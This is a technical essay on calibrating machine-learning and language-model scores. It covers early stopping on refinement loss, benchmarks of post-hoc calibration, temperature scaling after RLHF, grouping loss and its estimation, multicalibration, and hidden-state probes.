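If the level of the scores is easy to repair, it shouldn't influence when training stops. Early stopping, the usual practice, keeps the model from the epoch with the lowest validation loss, which is the sum of calibration loss and refinement loss. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues show that these two losses often reach their lowest points at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total may minimize neither. They propose choosing the epoch with the lowest refinement loss and calibrating afterwards.

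This requires an estimate of the refinement loss after each epoch. In theory, that is the loss that remains after the best possible correction, but searching through all possible corrections would badly overfit a finite validation set. Berta and colleagues instead fit only a temperature T after each epoch and keep the epoch with the lowest validation loss after scaling.

In the software example from the previous section, the model scored every answer 0.95, although it was right 90% of the time on the old release and 30% on the new one. Suppose further training makes its scores depend on the release number but leaves them inflated, at 0.999 for the old release and 0.95 for the new one.

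| | Log loss as is | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, 0.95 for all | 1.229 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Later version, 0.999 and 0.95 | 1.402 | 0.605 | 0.468 |

Ordinary early stopping keeps the earlier version and discards the later one, which is the only version that distinguishes the releases. Stopping based on the loss measured after temperature scaling keeps the later version, and a correction with an offset then recovers the true probabilities exactly. Training, rather than calibration, therefore removed the 0.09 of grouping loss in that example.

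Berta and colleagues tested the rule on two image networks, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, training each ten times on three datasets for 300 epochs. They applied temperature scaling after both stopping rules in this comparison, so the differences come only from the choice of epoch.

| Data and network | Log loss, usual stopping | Log loss, refinement stopping | Accuracy, usual | Accuracy, refinement |
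|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| House numbers, WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The gains are 2% to 4% of the log loss on the first two datasets and almost nothing on the third. On CIFAR-10, stopping training at the lowest Brier score did about as well, probably because the Brier score is less sensitive to inflated scores. The paper's opening plot shows the two minima far apart, but it comes from a run in which Berta and colleagues left out weight decay to exaggerate the effect.

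The comparison also covered 196 tabular datasets, using boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, stopping on refinement lowered the log loss in most cases. On smaller ones, the results were too noisy to show which rule was better, since a temperature fitted to a few hundred validation examples can overfit. Choosing the epoch by accuracy, which also ignores the level of the scores, often gave a poor log loss even after scaling. Accuracy measures only whether the top answer is right, so it is a crude guide to how well the scores separate cases.

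### When one temperature is exactly right

Berta and colleagues analyse a model with two equally common, normally distributed classes, in which one can calculate the temperature that removes the whole calibration loss. Within each class, the classifier's log-odds scores follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, s. If the average scores of the two classes differ by a·s, the error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

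Berta and colleagues call a the model's expertise and s its confidence. Multiplying the weights by a constant changes s but leaves a alone, and the refinement loss depends only on a. The model is calibrated exactly when s = a, so the right temperature is

$$T = \frac{s}{a}$$

Training does not guarantee that s equals a. A model with a = 2 gets about 16% of cases wrong. If s = 5, its scores are far too extreme, and setting T = 2.5 calibrates them perfectly.

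They then varied the amount of regularization in a logistic regression on data of this kind, which plays much the same role as varying the length of training. Calibration and refinement were again best at different settings. When most features were about equally informative, calibration reached its best point first, as it tends to in image recognition. When a few informative features were mixed in with many useless ones, refinement often reached its best point first, and in those cases it was best to stop earlier than usual. The predicted reduction in log loss was 2% in their main example and up to 25% where the two optima were furthest apart.

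One could try to get calibrated scores directly by changing the training loss. Berta and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2021), who found that such changes can improve calibration before post-hoc correction but not after it. If that holds generally, special training losses only do what a fitted temperature would have done anyway.

### How much correction gains in practice

*CalArena* reports the broadest test of the second step. Berta and colleagues collected 1,791 combinations of a trained model and a dataset, fitted each correction on held-out predictions, and measured its effect on test data. Their main measure, post-hoc improvement, is the Brier score before correction minus the score after it, so any damage a correction does to refinement lowers the measured improvement.

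The table shows the average improvement from temperature scaling, from the best method for each group, and from histogram binning with equal numbers of examples per bin. Negative values mean the correction made results worse.

| Models and data | Experiments | Temperature scaling | Best method | Equal-count binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular, two classes | 832 | 0.0024 | 0.0036 | −0.0044 |
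| Advanced tabular, two classes | 314 | 0.0014 | 0.0025 | −0.0030 |
| Images, two classes | 13 | 0.0281 | 0.0348 | 0.0260 |
| Classical tabular, several classes | 520 | 0.0041 | 0.0065 | −0.0439 |
| Advanced tabular, several classes | 84 | −0.0002 | 0.0003 | −0.0181 |
| Images, several classes | 20 | 0.0409 | 0.0517 | −0.0510 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 8 | 0.0032 | 0.0042 | −0.6506 |

Post-hoc calibration helps a great deal where the scores were badly inflated, as in many of the image networks. On tabular data the average gains are tiny, and for the two-class groups the confidence intervals include zero even for the best method. Tabular experiments make up almost all of the benchmark, so its size is weaker support for post-hoc calibration than it looks, though it does support the choice of method.

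Berta and colleagues rank methods by win rate, the share of rival methods that a method beats, averaged over experiments. For two classes, three formulas for adjusting the log-odds ranked highest: Platt scaling, quadratic scaling (which adds a squared term to Platt scaling) and beta calibration (which treats the two ends of the scale separately). For several classes, structured matrix scaling ranked first. It has as many parameters as matrix scaling, which overfitted badly in 2017, but it penalizes large parameters according to the number of examples and classes. On images with several classes, its win rate was nearly 0.95, compared with less than 0.2 for uncalibrated scores. Plain matrix scaling worsened the Brier score there by 0.10. Temperature scaling was seldom the best method, so the case for calibrating afterwards doesn't depend on using only one parameter.

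A correction can improve calibration and still ruin the forecasts. On ImageNet, equal-count binning lowered the ECE by 2.8 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 74 points. The Brier score worsened by 0.65. The benchmark does not report refinement loss separately, but if the calibration loss fell, as the lower ECE suggests, the refinement loss must have risen by more than 0.65.

Arithmetic can account for most of this. The method handles each class separately and sorts the images into ten bins by their score for that class. With 1,000 equally common classes, each class has only 0.1% of the images, but its top bin holds 10% of them. Even if that bin contains every member of the class, only 1% of its images are members, so no class can get a corrected value above about 1% before normalization. A typical image lands in the top bin for about 100 classes, so the right class is tied with many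 others. Temperature scaling can't lose information this way because it is one-to-one.

Berta and colleagues leave language models to future work and note that only a few of the methods could handle next-token prediction, where every token in the vocabulary is a class.

### Language models after post-training

For language models, the closest result to the 2017 one comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt listed the options with letters. They also tested a version trained to be helpful and harmless through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Its calibration looked very poor, but dividing its logits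 by T = 2.5 largely repaired the calibration curves on three evaluations.

The same temperature worked on all three, which is encouraging because three unrelated distortions would be unlikely to have the same fix. Kadavath and colleagues note a similar pattern in earlier work on gender bias, where models given this kind of training had bias scores much like those of a basic language model at a lower temperature. But they describe their temperature test as a quick experiment, and they show the results as curves without giving error figures before and after the adjustment.

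OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots a larger model's calibration before and after post-training. On a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model's points lie almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE is 0.074. OpenAI did not plot a temperature-corrected version, so the plots don't show whether adjusting a single temperature would have restored the calibration. Both results are several years old and concern superseded models.

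Whether a temperature can undo post-training depends on what the training rewarded. A common form of reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the pretrained model gives to answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and β the strength of the penalty. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

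Now define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r(y) and putting the result into J gives J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero when π = π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the optimum.

Suppose the reward is higher for answers that the pretrained model already found likely, in the exact form $r = c \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$ with c > 0. Then

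$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + c/\beta}$$

This only sharpens the distribution. It multiplies all log-probabilities by 1 + c/β, so temperature scaling with T = 1 + c/β restores the pretrained probabilities exactly. For example, with c/β = 1.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 84%, 15% and 1%, and temperature scaling with T = 2.5 restores the original values. If the pretrained model was calibrated, the corrected model is too.

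Temperature scaling cannot undo the effect of any other kind of reward. For a temperature T to restore $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the logits $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta$ divided by T must equal $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$ up to a constant, which requires $r = \beta(T-1)\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$ plus a constant. The constant can differ between questions, but T must be the same for all of them.

Temperature scaling can mostly undo the overconfidence that comes from rewarding right answers. Suppose each question has two options, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the pretrained model is calibrated and already uses everything the policy can learn about a new question. The average reward for an answer is then its pretrained probability p. With β = 1/6, post-training turns values of p of 60%, 90% and 99% into 83%, 99.9% and 99.997%. A temperature of 3.2 brings them back to 62%, 90% and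 96%. This leaves the most probable answers underconfident, but a more flexible correction that keeps the probabilities in the same order could fix that.

A reward unrelated to correctness can distort the probabilities in a way that temperature scaling can't undo. Suppose that raters like the tone of the second answer in the three-option example, and that the bonus multiplies its weight by 6. The probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 24%, 72% and 4%, and the second answer now ranks first at every positive temperature. Fitting T over many such questions may still make the scores match the observed frequencies on average, but it can't restore the first answer's probability to 60%. Someone who knew which answers had earned the bonus could subtract its effect from the logits, but the scores alone don't provide that information.

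Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature adjustment can fix. Their T = 2.5 result is good evidence that the distortion in one 2022 policy was mostly sharpening. Someone has to check whether the same is true of any later model.

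## The case that calibrated scores can mislead on individual cases

Temperature scaling can calibrate a model's scores without removing their grouping loss, the error that comes from differences in true probability among cases with the same score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues argue that this remaining error casts doubt on using calibrated models for individual decisions. The disagreement is about how large grouping loss is in real models and what anyone can do about it, since everyone accepts that it can exist.

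### What grouping loss costs in a decision

In the talk *Uncertainty in the LLM era*, Varoquaux (2025) uses decision theory to work out when a wrong probability does harm. His rule is easy to apply to the earlier software example, in which the model was right on 90% of questions about the old release and 30% about the new one. The model scored every answer 0.95 before recalibration and 0.6 afterwards.

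Suppose a programmer can rely on an answer or spend 10 minutes checking it, and would lose c minutes to an error that slips through. Relying on an answer that is right with probability Q loses c(1 − Q) minutes on average, so it is better than checking when Q is above t = 1 − 10/c. Making the wrong choice because of a score wastes c·|Q − t| minutes on average. The last three columns give the average time lost per answer, including time spent checking, for a programmer who trusts the original score, the recalibrated score or the true probabilities.

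| Cost of a missed error | Threshold | Score of 0.95 | Score of 0.6 | True probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 17% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 20 minutes | 50% | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 40 minutes | 75% | 16 | 10 | 7 |

When a missed error wastes a lot of time, recalibration saves 6 minutes per answer, because the programmer checks every answer instead of trusting them all. Grouping loss wastes another 3 minutes, since most of the checks on old-release answers are unnecessary. When a missed error wastes 20 minutes, recalibration changes nothing, because 0.95 and 0.6 are both above the threshold, and the programmer keeps relying on new-release answers that are usually wrong. Grouping loss affects a decision only when the true probabilities behind a score lie on both sides of the threshold, so it does no harm in the case where a missed error wastes the least time, because both probabilities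 are above the threshold.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a classifier that is calibrated and has the best possible accuracy, although its scores differ from the true probabilities everywhere. For example, half of the cases with a score of 0.7 could have a true probability of 0.55 and the other half 0.85. "Yes" is the best guess for all of them, so no other classifier could be more accurate on them, but anyone using a decision threshold of 0.6 or 0.8 would treat half of them wrongly.

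### Bounding the grouping loss from below

Nobody can observe the true probability of a single case, but it is possible to observe averages over many cases. Suppose 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are right, and some feature of the input splits them into two equal regions where 60% and 80% are right. Each region's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the true probabilities have a variance of at least 0.1² = 0.01. They may also vary inside each region, which would only add to the total. With R for the region, Perez-Lebel and colleagues write the grouping loss under the Brier score as

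$$\mathrm{GL} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S,R] \mid S)\bigr]}_{\text{between regions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Q \mid S,R)\bigr]}_{\text{inside regions}}$$

The first term is measurable and the second can't be negative, so the first is a lower bound on the whole.

The bound is only useful if outcome rates differ a lot between regions. To find such regions, Perez-Lebel and colleagues fit a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the cases by whether an activation in the network's second-to-last layer is above a cut-off. They fit the tree on half of the data and measure the outcome rates on the other half, so a split that only follows chance patterns in the first half does not raise the bound.

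The raw estimate is still too high, partly because of sampling noise. Suppose both regions have a true rate of 70% and contain 30 cases each. Each observed rate then has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 / 30 = 0.007, and the squared distance of the two rates from their common mean will average 0.0035, although the grouping loss is zero. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of this excess,

$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\frac{\hat\mu_j(1-\hat\mu_j)}{n_j-1} - \frac{\hat c(1-\hat c)}{n-1}$$

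where region j has $n_j$ cases and an observed rate of $\hat\mu_j$, and all n cases together have a rate of $\hat c$. In the example this averages exactly 0.0035.

The method sorts the scores into 15 bins, which also inflates the estimate because merging different scores adds grouping loss. The correction is to estimate a smooth calibration curve and subtract its variance within each bin. In simulations where the true grouping loss was known, the uncorrected estimate was far too high, while the corrected one was slightly below the true value as long as the regions were small enough.

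### The measurements of 2022

Perez-Lebel and colleagues first applied the method to image networks trained on ImageNet photographs. They tested the networks on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 pictures showing 200 of the same classes in forms such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. The table gives a selection of the results, with both losses measured on the Brier scale.

| Network | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss, at least | Grouping loss after isotonic regression, at least |
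|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| ViT L-16 | 27.4% | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ResNet-152 | 27.8% | 0.082 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Inception | 27.3% | 0.200 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| AlexNet | 12.6% | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Isotonic regression cut the calibration loss of every network to 0.001 or less but barely changed the grouping loss. The square root of the grouping loss is the typical distance between a calibrated score and the true probability. For the recalibrated ConvNeXt Large, that distance is at least 0.24, so a calibrated score of 0.5 might typically cover cases with true probabilities of about 0.25 and 0.75. Nearly all of Inception's measurable error, by contrast, was calibration loss, which a simple correction removed.

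The same networks had almost no measurable grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where no estimate exceeded 0.003. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found similar results for BART, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic. On the five topics it had trained on, the estimated grouping loss was zero, and on five new topics it was 0.015, both before and after recalibration. The estimate is a lower bound, so zero doesn't rule out grouping loss, because the tree may have missed the relevant split. But the 2022 evidence supports the critics mainly for unfamiliar data, and none of these models is current.

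### Grouping loss in language models

*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) develops more efficient estimators and applies them to language models that answer questions, including questions with no certain answer. It finds substantial grouping loss, which decreased with model size.

It is unclear how instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, affects grouping loss. The abstract of *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* in the conference proceedings says that instruction tuning reduces grouping loss, but the abstract on the conference website says that instruction tuning amplifies it. The paper is therefore weak support for either claim.

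Melo and colleagues also use their estimates in a cascade, which sends each question to a cheap model first and passes some on to more expensive ones. Varoquaux compares asking what shirt he is wearing today with asking when Einstein was born. A small model may have the same low confidence in both answers. A larger model will probably give Einstein's birthday correctly, but it can't determine the shirt, because neither the question nor its training data contains that information. Passing on every question with a low score therefore wastes money on questions the larger model can't answer either. Melo and colleagues instead estimate how much a better model could improve the decision with the same information, and they pass a question on when that amount is large. They report higher accuracy at a lower cost than competing methods. In Varoquaux's talk, the cascade consists of four Llama models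 with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

### Correcting known groups

*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) studies grouping loss in language models. Varoquaux uses an example from that work in which Mistral 7B, a small open model, gives people's dates of birth. He draws separate calibration curves for people from Germany, the United States, India, France and China, and argues that calibration controls only the average over such groups. A single temperature has to treat all five groups alike, but when the relevant groups are known, each can be given its own temperature.

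Separate corrections are awkward when groups overlap. Someone may want scores that are calibrated for questions about the new release, for questions from beginners, and for questions that are both. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration in every group of a chosen collection at once:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s,\ X \in G) \approx s \quad \text{for every group } G \text{ and score } s$$

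One way to achieve this is to find a group and a score level where the average outcome differs from the score by more than some tolerance, shift the scores of those cases by the difference, and repeat until no such group remains. Shifting a set of scores by their average error δ reduces the Brier score on that set by δ². If the set contains a share γ of all cases, the overall Brier score falls by γδ². The overall Brier score starts at 1 or less and can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. With a tolerance of 0.1 and no set smaller than 5% of the cases, each step lowers it by at least 0.0005, so there can be at most 2,000 steps.

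In the software example, two steps remove the whole grouping loss of 0.09. The first raises the score for the old release from 0.6 to 0.9, and the second lowers the score for the new release from 0.6 to 0.3. Each step reduces the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045.

### Finding groups that nobody has named

Multicalibration needs a list of groups in advance, and the groups that matter may not be on it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for them automatically. They estimate how far the score is from the true probability at each input x,

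$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y - S \mid X = x] = Q(x) - S(x)$$

which is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident.

Each example provides only one noisy value of Y − S, so the method averages over similar examples. A small network reads the language model's last hidden state (the list of numbers from which the model computes the next token) and maps each question to a point in a new space. The estimate of δ at a question is the average of Y − S over nearby training questions, with more weight on closer ones. Training arranges the points so that these local averages are as far from zero as possible. This separates overconfident cases from underconfident ones, because their errors would cancel if they were averaged together. Isolating every training question would also produce averages far from zero, since a single Y − S usually is, but a penalty on sparse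 neighbourhoods prevents this.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar applied the method to twelve models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and no post-training, using four datasets. MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA contain multiple-choice questions, and those in MedMCQA are all medical. HH-RLHF contains pairs of chatbot replies, and the model has to predict which one a person preferred. For each model on each dataset, they marked the regions where the estimated δ was below −0.05 or above 0.05, then measured calibration error in each region on held-out data with a smoothed version of the ECE. The table shows how much higher this error was in the worse region than on the whole test set.

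| Models, by size | HH-RLHF | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3: 1.7B, 4B, 8B | 0.083, 0.101, 0.132 | 0.074, 0.062, 0.069 | 0.013, 0.031, 0.066 | 0.002, 0.002, 0.002 |
| Ministral 3: 3B, 8B, 14B | 0.060, 0.003, 0.118 | 0.033, 0.081, 0.010 | 0.026, 0.051, 0.046 | 0.048, 0.046, 0.057 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2: 1B, 3B, 8B | 0.011, 0.106, 0.002 | 0.038, 0.124, 0.064 | 0.005, 0.015, 0.029 | 0.084, 0.064, 0.082 |
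| Gemma 3: 1B, 4B, 12B | 0.067, 0.002, 0.040 | 0.002, 0.020, 0.026 | 0.110, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.002, 0.004, 0.002 |

The gap is at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 combinations and close to zero in many others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state that in those 18 the worse region contains 41% of the test examples on average, but the sizes they list for each combination average only about 26%, and one region holds less than 1%. They also report that the spread of δ increases with model size in several families, but this is at most a loose tendency, because the gaps in the table rise steadily with size in only four of the sixteen combinations of family and dataset. This tendency doesn't directly contradict Melo and colleagues' finding that grouping loss shrinks with scale, because the two teams measured different quantities.

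The gaps reflect calibration loss as well as grouping loss. The average of δ² is the sum of the two, so δ also varies when the size of the miscalibration depends only on the score. For example, scores B from the first section had an ECE of 0.20 overall and 0.40 for the hardest 20 answers, but isotonic regression removed this entire gap of 0.20 without using the questions.

Chance and the search for bad regions can also produce a gap. To check this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the training labels and repeated the whole search 20 times for each of six combinations. The real gap was always larger than the average gap from shuffled labels, for example 0.124 compared with 0.025 for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU. But for Qwen 3 8B on HH-RLHF, shuffled labels gave an average gap of 0.063, large enough to count among the 18. This may be because shuffling randomizes the outcomes but leaves the scores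 unchanged, so high scores still look overconfident and low ones underconfident.

The better evidence for grouping loss is therefore the comparison with corrections that use only the score. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration on the test set overall, but their effect within the regions was inconsistent, and they often worsened scores that had been well calibrated. Shifting each score by the local estimate of δ improved both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without harming the rest. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was largest where δ varied most. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar plot these gains without giving an average figure, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The comparison also somewhat favours their method, because they use the same estimate of δ to select the regions and to correct the scores.

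The overconfident and underconfident regions don't correspond to obvious categories. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 8B's regions each contained a mixture of school subjects, so correcting each subject separately would have missed much of the pattern.

### Classes that overlap

Chidambaram and Ge (2023) prove in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* that overfitting can do damage that no temperature can repair. This goes beyond the defenders' account, in which overfitting inflates the scores but leaves the information in them intact.

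In their simplest case there are k classes, which come in pairs. Each class covers an interval of length 1, and the two intervals of a pair overlap over a length of 1 − α. An input in the overlap belongs to either class with a probability of 1/2, but each training example has only one label. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The model fits every training example, so that the logit of the labelled class exceeds all others by more than ln k, while the other logits differ from one another by no more than a constant.
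- The logit of the labelled class hardly changes in a small neighbourhood around enough of the training examples in the overlap.
- T has the best possible value, chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities.

Suppose, for example, that wolves and huskies look alike in some of the images. Near a training image labelled "wolf", the model gives "wolf" a large logit and gives "husky" the same low logit as "teapot". Raising T takes probability away from "wolf" and spreads it evenly over all the other classes. If "wolf" ends up with probability p, then "husky" gets only (1 − p)/(k − 1), when both should have 1/2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities is

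$$-\ln 2 - \tfrac12 \ln p - \tfrac12 \ln \frac{1-p}{k-1}$$

This divergence is lowest at p = 1/2, where it equals ½ ln(k − 1). With 1,000 classes, that is 3.45 nats, and "husky" has a probability of 0.05% instead of 50%. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the average divergence over all inputs is at least on the order of (1 − α − 1/k) ln k. This lower bound grows with the overlap and the number of classes, and with many classes the best temperature is asymptotically no better than random guessing.

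How far this applies to real networks depends on the first assumption. Chidambaram and Ge trained a ResNeXt-50, an image network, on CIFAR-10 and found that the highest logit on the training images averaged 14.6 and the second highest 0.4. This supports assuming a large lead for the labelled class. It is less clear that a real network would rate "husky" no higher than "teapot" for a picture of a wolf. If "husky" has even a moderately higher logit than the unrelated classes, raising T will give it more of the probability.

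The theorem also applies only to temperature scaling. If the classes of each pair overlap completely, a matrix correction that replaces both the "husky" and "wolf" logits with their sum restores the 50–50 split. With partial overlap this fails, because the logits look the same for an ambiguous wolf as for an unmistakable one.

The change in training that succeeds is based on Mixup, which trains a model on blends of examples. For instance, a blend of 70% of a wolf image and 30% of a husky image is labelled 70% "wolf" and 30% "husky". The model then has to give intermediate probabilities between training examples, so it can't stay almost certain everywhere near each one. Chidambaram and Ge's proof requires a version that blends d + 1 nearby examples, where d is the number of input dimensions. They show that this version calibrates well on some of the distributions where ordinary training followed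 by temperature scaling fails. It is impractical when d is large, but they conjecture that blending two examples is enough for neural networks. In their experiments on standard image datasets with added label noise, ordinary Mixup did significantly better than ordinary training on several measures of calibration.

Mixup uses the same images and labels as ordinary training, so it adds no new information. The training data already contained information about which classes overlap, but ordinary training did not preserve it in the logits. This is an exception to the finding by Wang and colleagues, cited in the previous section, that changing the training loss does not help when a post-hoc correction follows.

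### What the critics' methods require

Defenders of post-hoc calibration can reply that none of these results contradicts their position. The methods that reduce grouping loss all use more than the score: multicalibration uses group membership, the correction by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar uses hidden states, and Mixup retrains the model. The first two leave the model unchanged and fit their corrections on labelled data, so they count as post-hoc calibration in a broad sense. But someone who has only the scores, for instance from a commercial model, can't use hidden states and may not know which groups matter.

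These methods also need many more labels than temperature scaling. At 100 labels per group, 200 nationalities require 20,000 labels, or 200,000 if each nationality needs a separate estimate at each of ten score levels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained their correction on 80% of each dataset, and the datasets had about 12,000 to 193,000 examples.

Splitting a group helps only if the difference between its parts outweighs the extra noise. Suppose a group with an accuracy of 70% consists of two equal halves with accuracies of 60% and 80%. Separate estimates remove a grouping loss of 0.01, but each uses only half the labels, which adds about 0.19/n to the Brier score for n labels in total. The split therefore helps only with more than about 20 labels. If the halves have accuracies of 68% and 72%, the possible gain is only 0.0004, and the split needs more than 500 labels to help.

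Even checking calibration on ever more groups doesn't guarantee correct probabilities for individual cases. Perez-Lebel and colleagues accept that no method can guarantee these in general, citing Vovk and colleagues (2005) and Barber (2020). To see why, imagine a world where every answer has a 60% chance of being right, and another where each question's outcome is fixed in advance. In the second world, 60% of the questions, scattered without any pattern, are certain to get a right answer, and the rest are certain to get a wrong one. Unless a question comes up twice, data from the two worlds look exactly the same. Yet a constant score of 0.6 is perfect in the first world and has a grouping loss of 0.24 in the second. Factual questions with a definite answer arguably belong to the second world.

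Estimates for a single case therefore depend on assuming that similar inputs behave alike, and on choosing what counts as similar. The lower bound on grouping loss avoids this assumption because it concerns only averages over regions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also want an upper bound, which could certify that a model has little grouping loss. The example of the two worlds shows that no such bound is possible unless the data contain several independent outcomes for the same case or the user assumes that similar cases have similar probabilities.

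## The case that the model knows more than its score shows

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a model's last hidden state to find overconfident answers that the scores alone could not separate from the rest. On a more general view, much of the information a score seems to lack is inside the model but is lost when the score is computed. A correction with access to more of the model than its score could then recover that information.

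### Where a score loses information

A language model's last hidden state holds thousands of numbers, and a score keeps only one. Let H be the hidden state, and let the input X include the model's answer when the score is about a finished answer. Since S is a function of H and H is a function of X, the chain from the second section gains a link:

$$I(Y; g(S)) \le I(Y; S) \le I(Y; H) \le I(Y; X)$$

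A correction that reads the hidden state can therefore get past I(Y; S), as far as I(Y; H).

In the software example, a hidden state that records which release a question is about would let a classifier assign a confidence of 0.9 to answers about the old release and 0.3 to answers about the new one. The classifier still couldn't separate the right answers about the new release from the wrong ones unless the hidden state held more information. So a model that lacks a fact can still contain a sign that the fact is missing, and most of the evidence below is about such signs.

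A classifier that reads the hidden state H may improve the scores even if the model didn't "know" its answer was doubtful. H may contain only the release number, while the classifier learns from its labels that answers about new releases tend to be wrong. Where that knowledge came from doesn't matter to someone who only wants better scores, but it does matter on a new subject, where a pattern learned from the labels may no longer hold.

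### Training a model to predict whether it knows

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, using only the question. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added an output that takes the hidden state at the question's last token as input, and trained it with log loss. This training also changed the rest of the model, so P(IK) comes from a fine-tuned copy and is not strictly post-hoc calibration.

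The table shows AUROC and Brier score for the largest (52-billion-parameter) model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together.

| Tested on | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA, missing words in stories | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
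| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K, maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well but had a mediocre Brier score. Much of its error there was therefore probably calibration loss, which a simple correction could have removed. On LAMBADA, P(IK) was low for every question, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 one gets by always stating 50%. GSM8K is the best test because it was in neither training set. Training on more tasks improved discrimination there, raising the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752. Kadavath and colleagues did not compare P(IK) with a temperature-scaled answer probability, so it is unknown how much P(IK) gains over scaling with a single temperature.

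P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model, rather than what this particular model knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained it on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different pretraining data. A alone answered 650 of the test questions correctly, and B alone answered 826.

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
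| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model's P(IK) is only 5 to 7 percentage points higher on the questions it got right itself. P(IK) reflects something about the individual model, but much of its ability to separate questions the model can answer from those it can't may come from how hard the questions are in general.

### Classifiers trained on hidden states

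A method that needs less compute leaves the model unchanged and trains a small classifier, called a probe, on its hidden states. Some probes predict whether a statement in the input is true, and others predict whether the model's own answer is right. Both need labelled examples, and both can improve discrimination because they don't depend on the score. It is still unclear whether they detect truth in general or only patterns in their training data.

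Early results were discouraging. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) recounts that Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested classifiers Azaria and Mitchell had built a year earlier and found that the classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for answer correctness failed to transfer to markedly different tasks, and that probes trained on different tasks shared few features.

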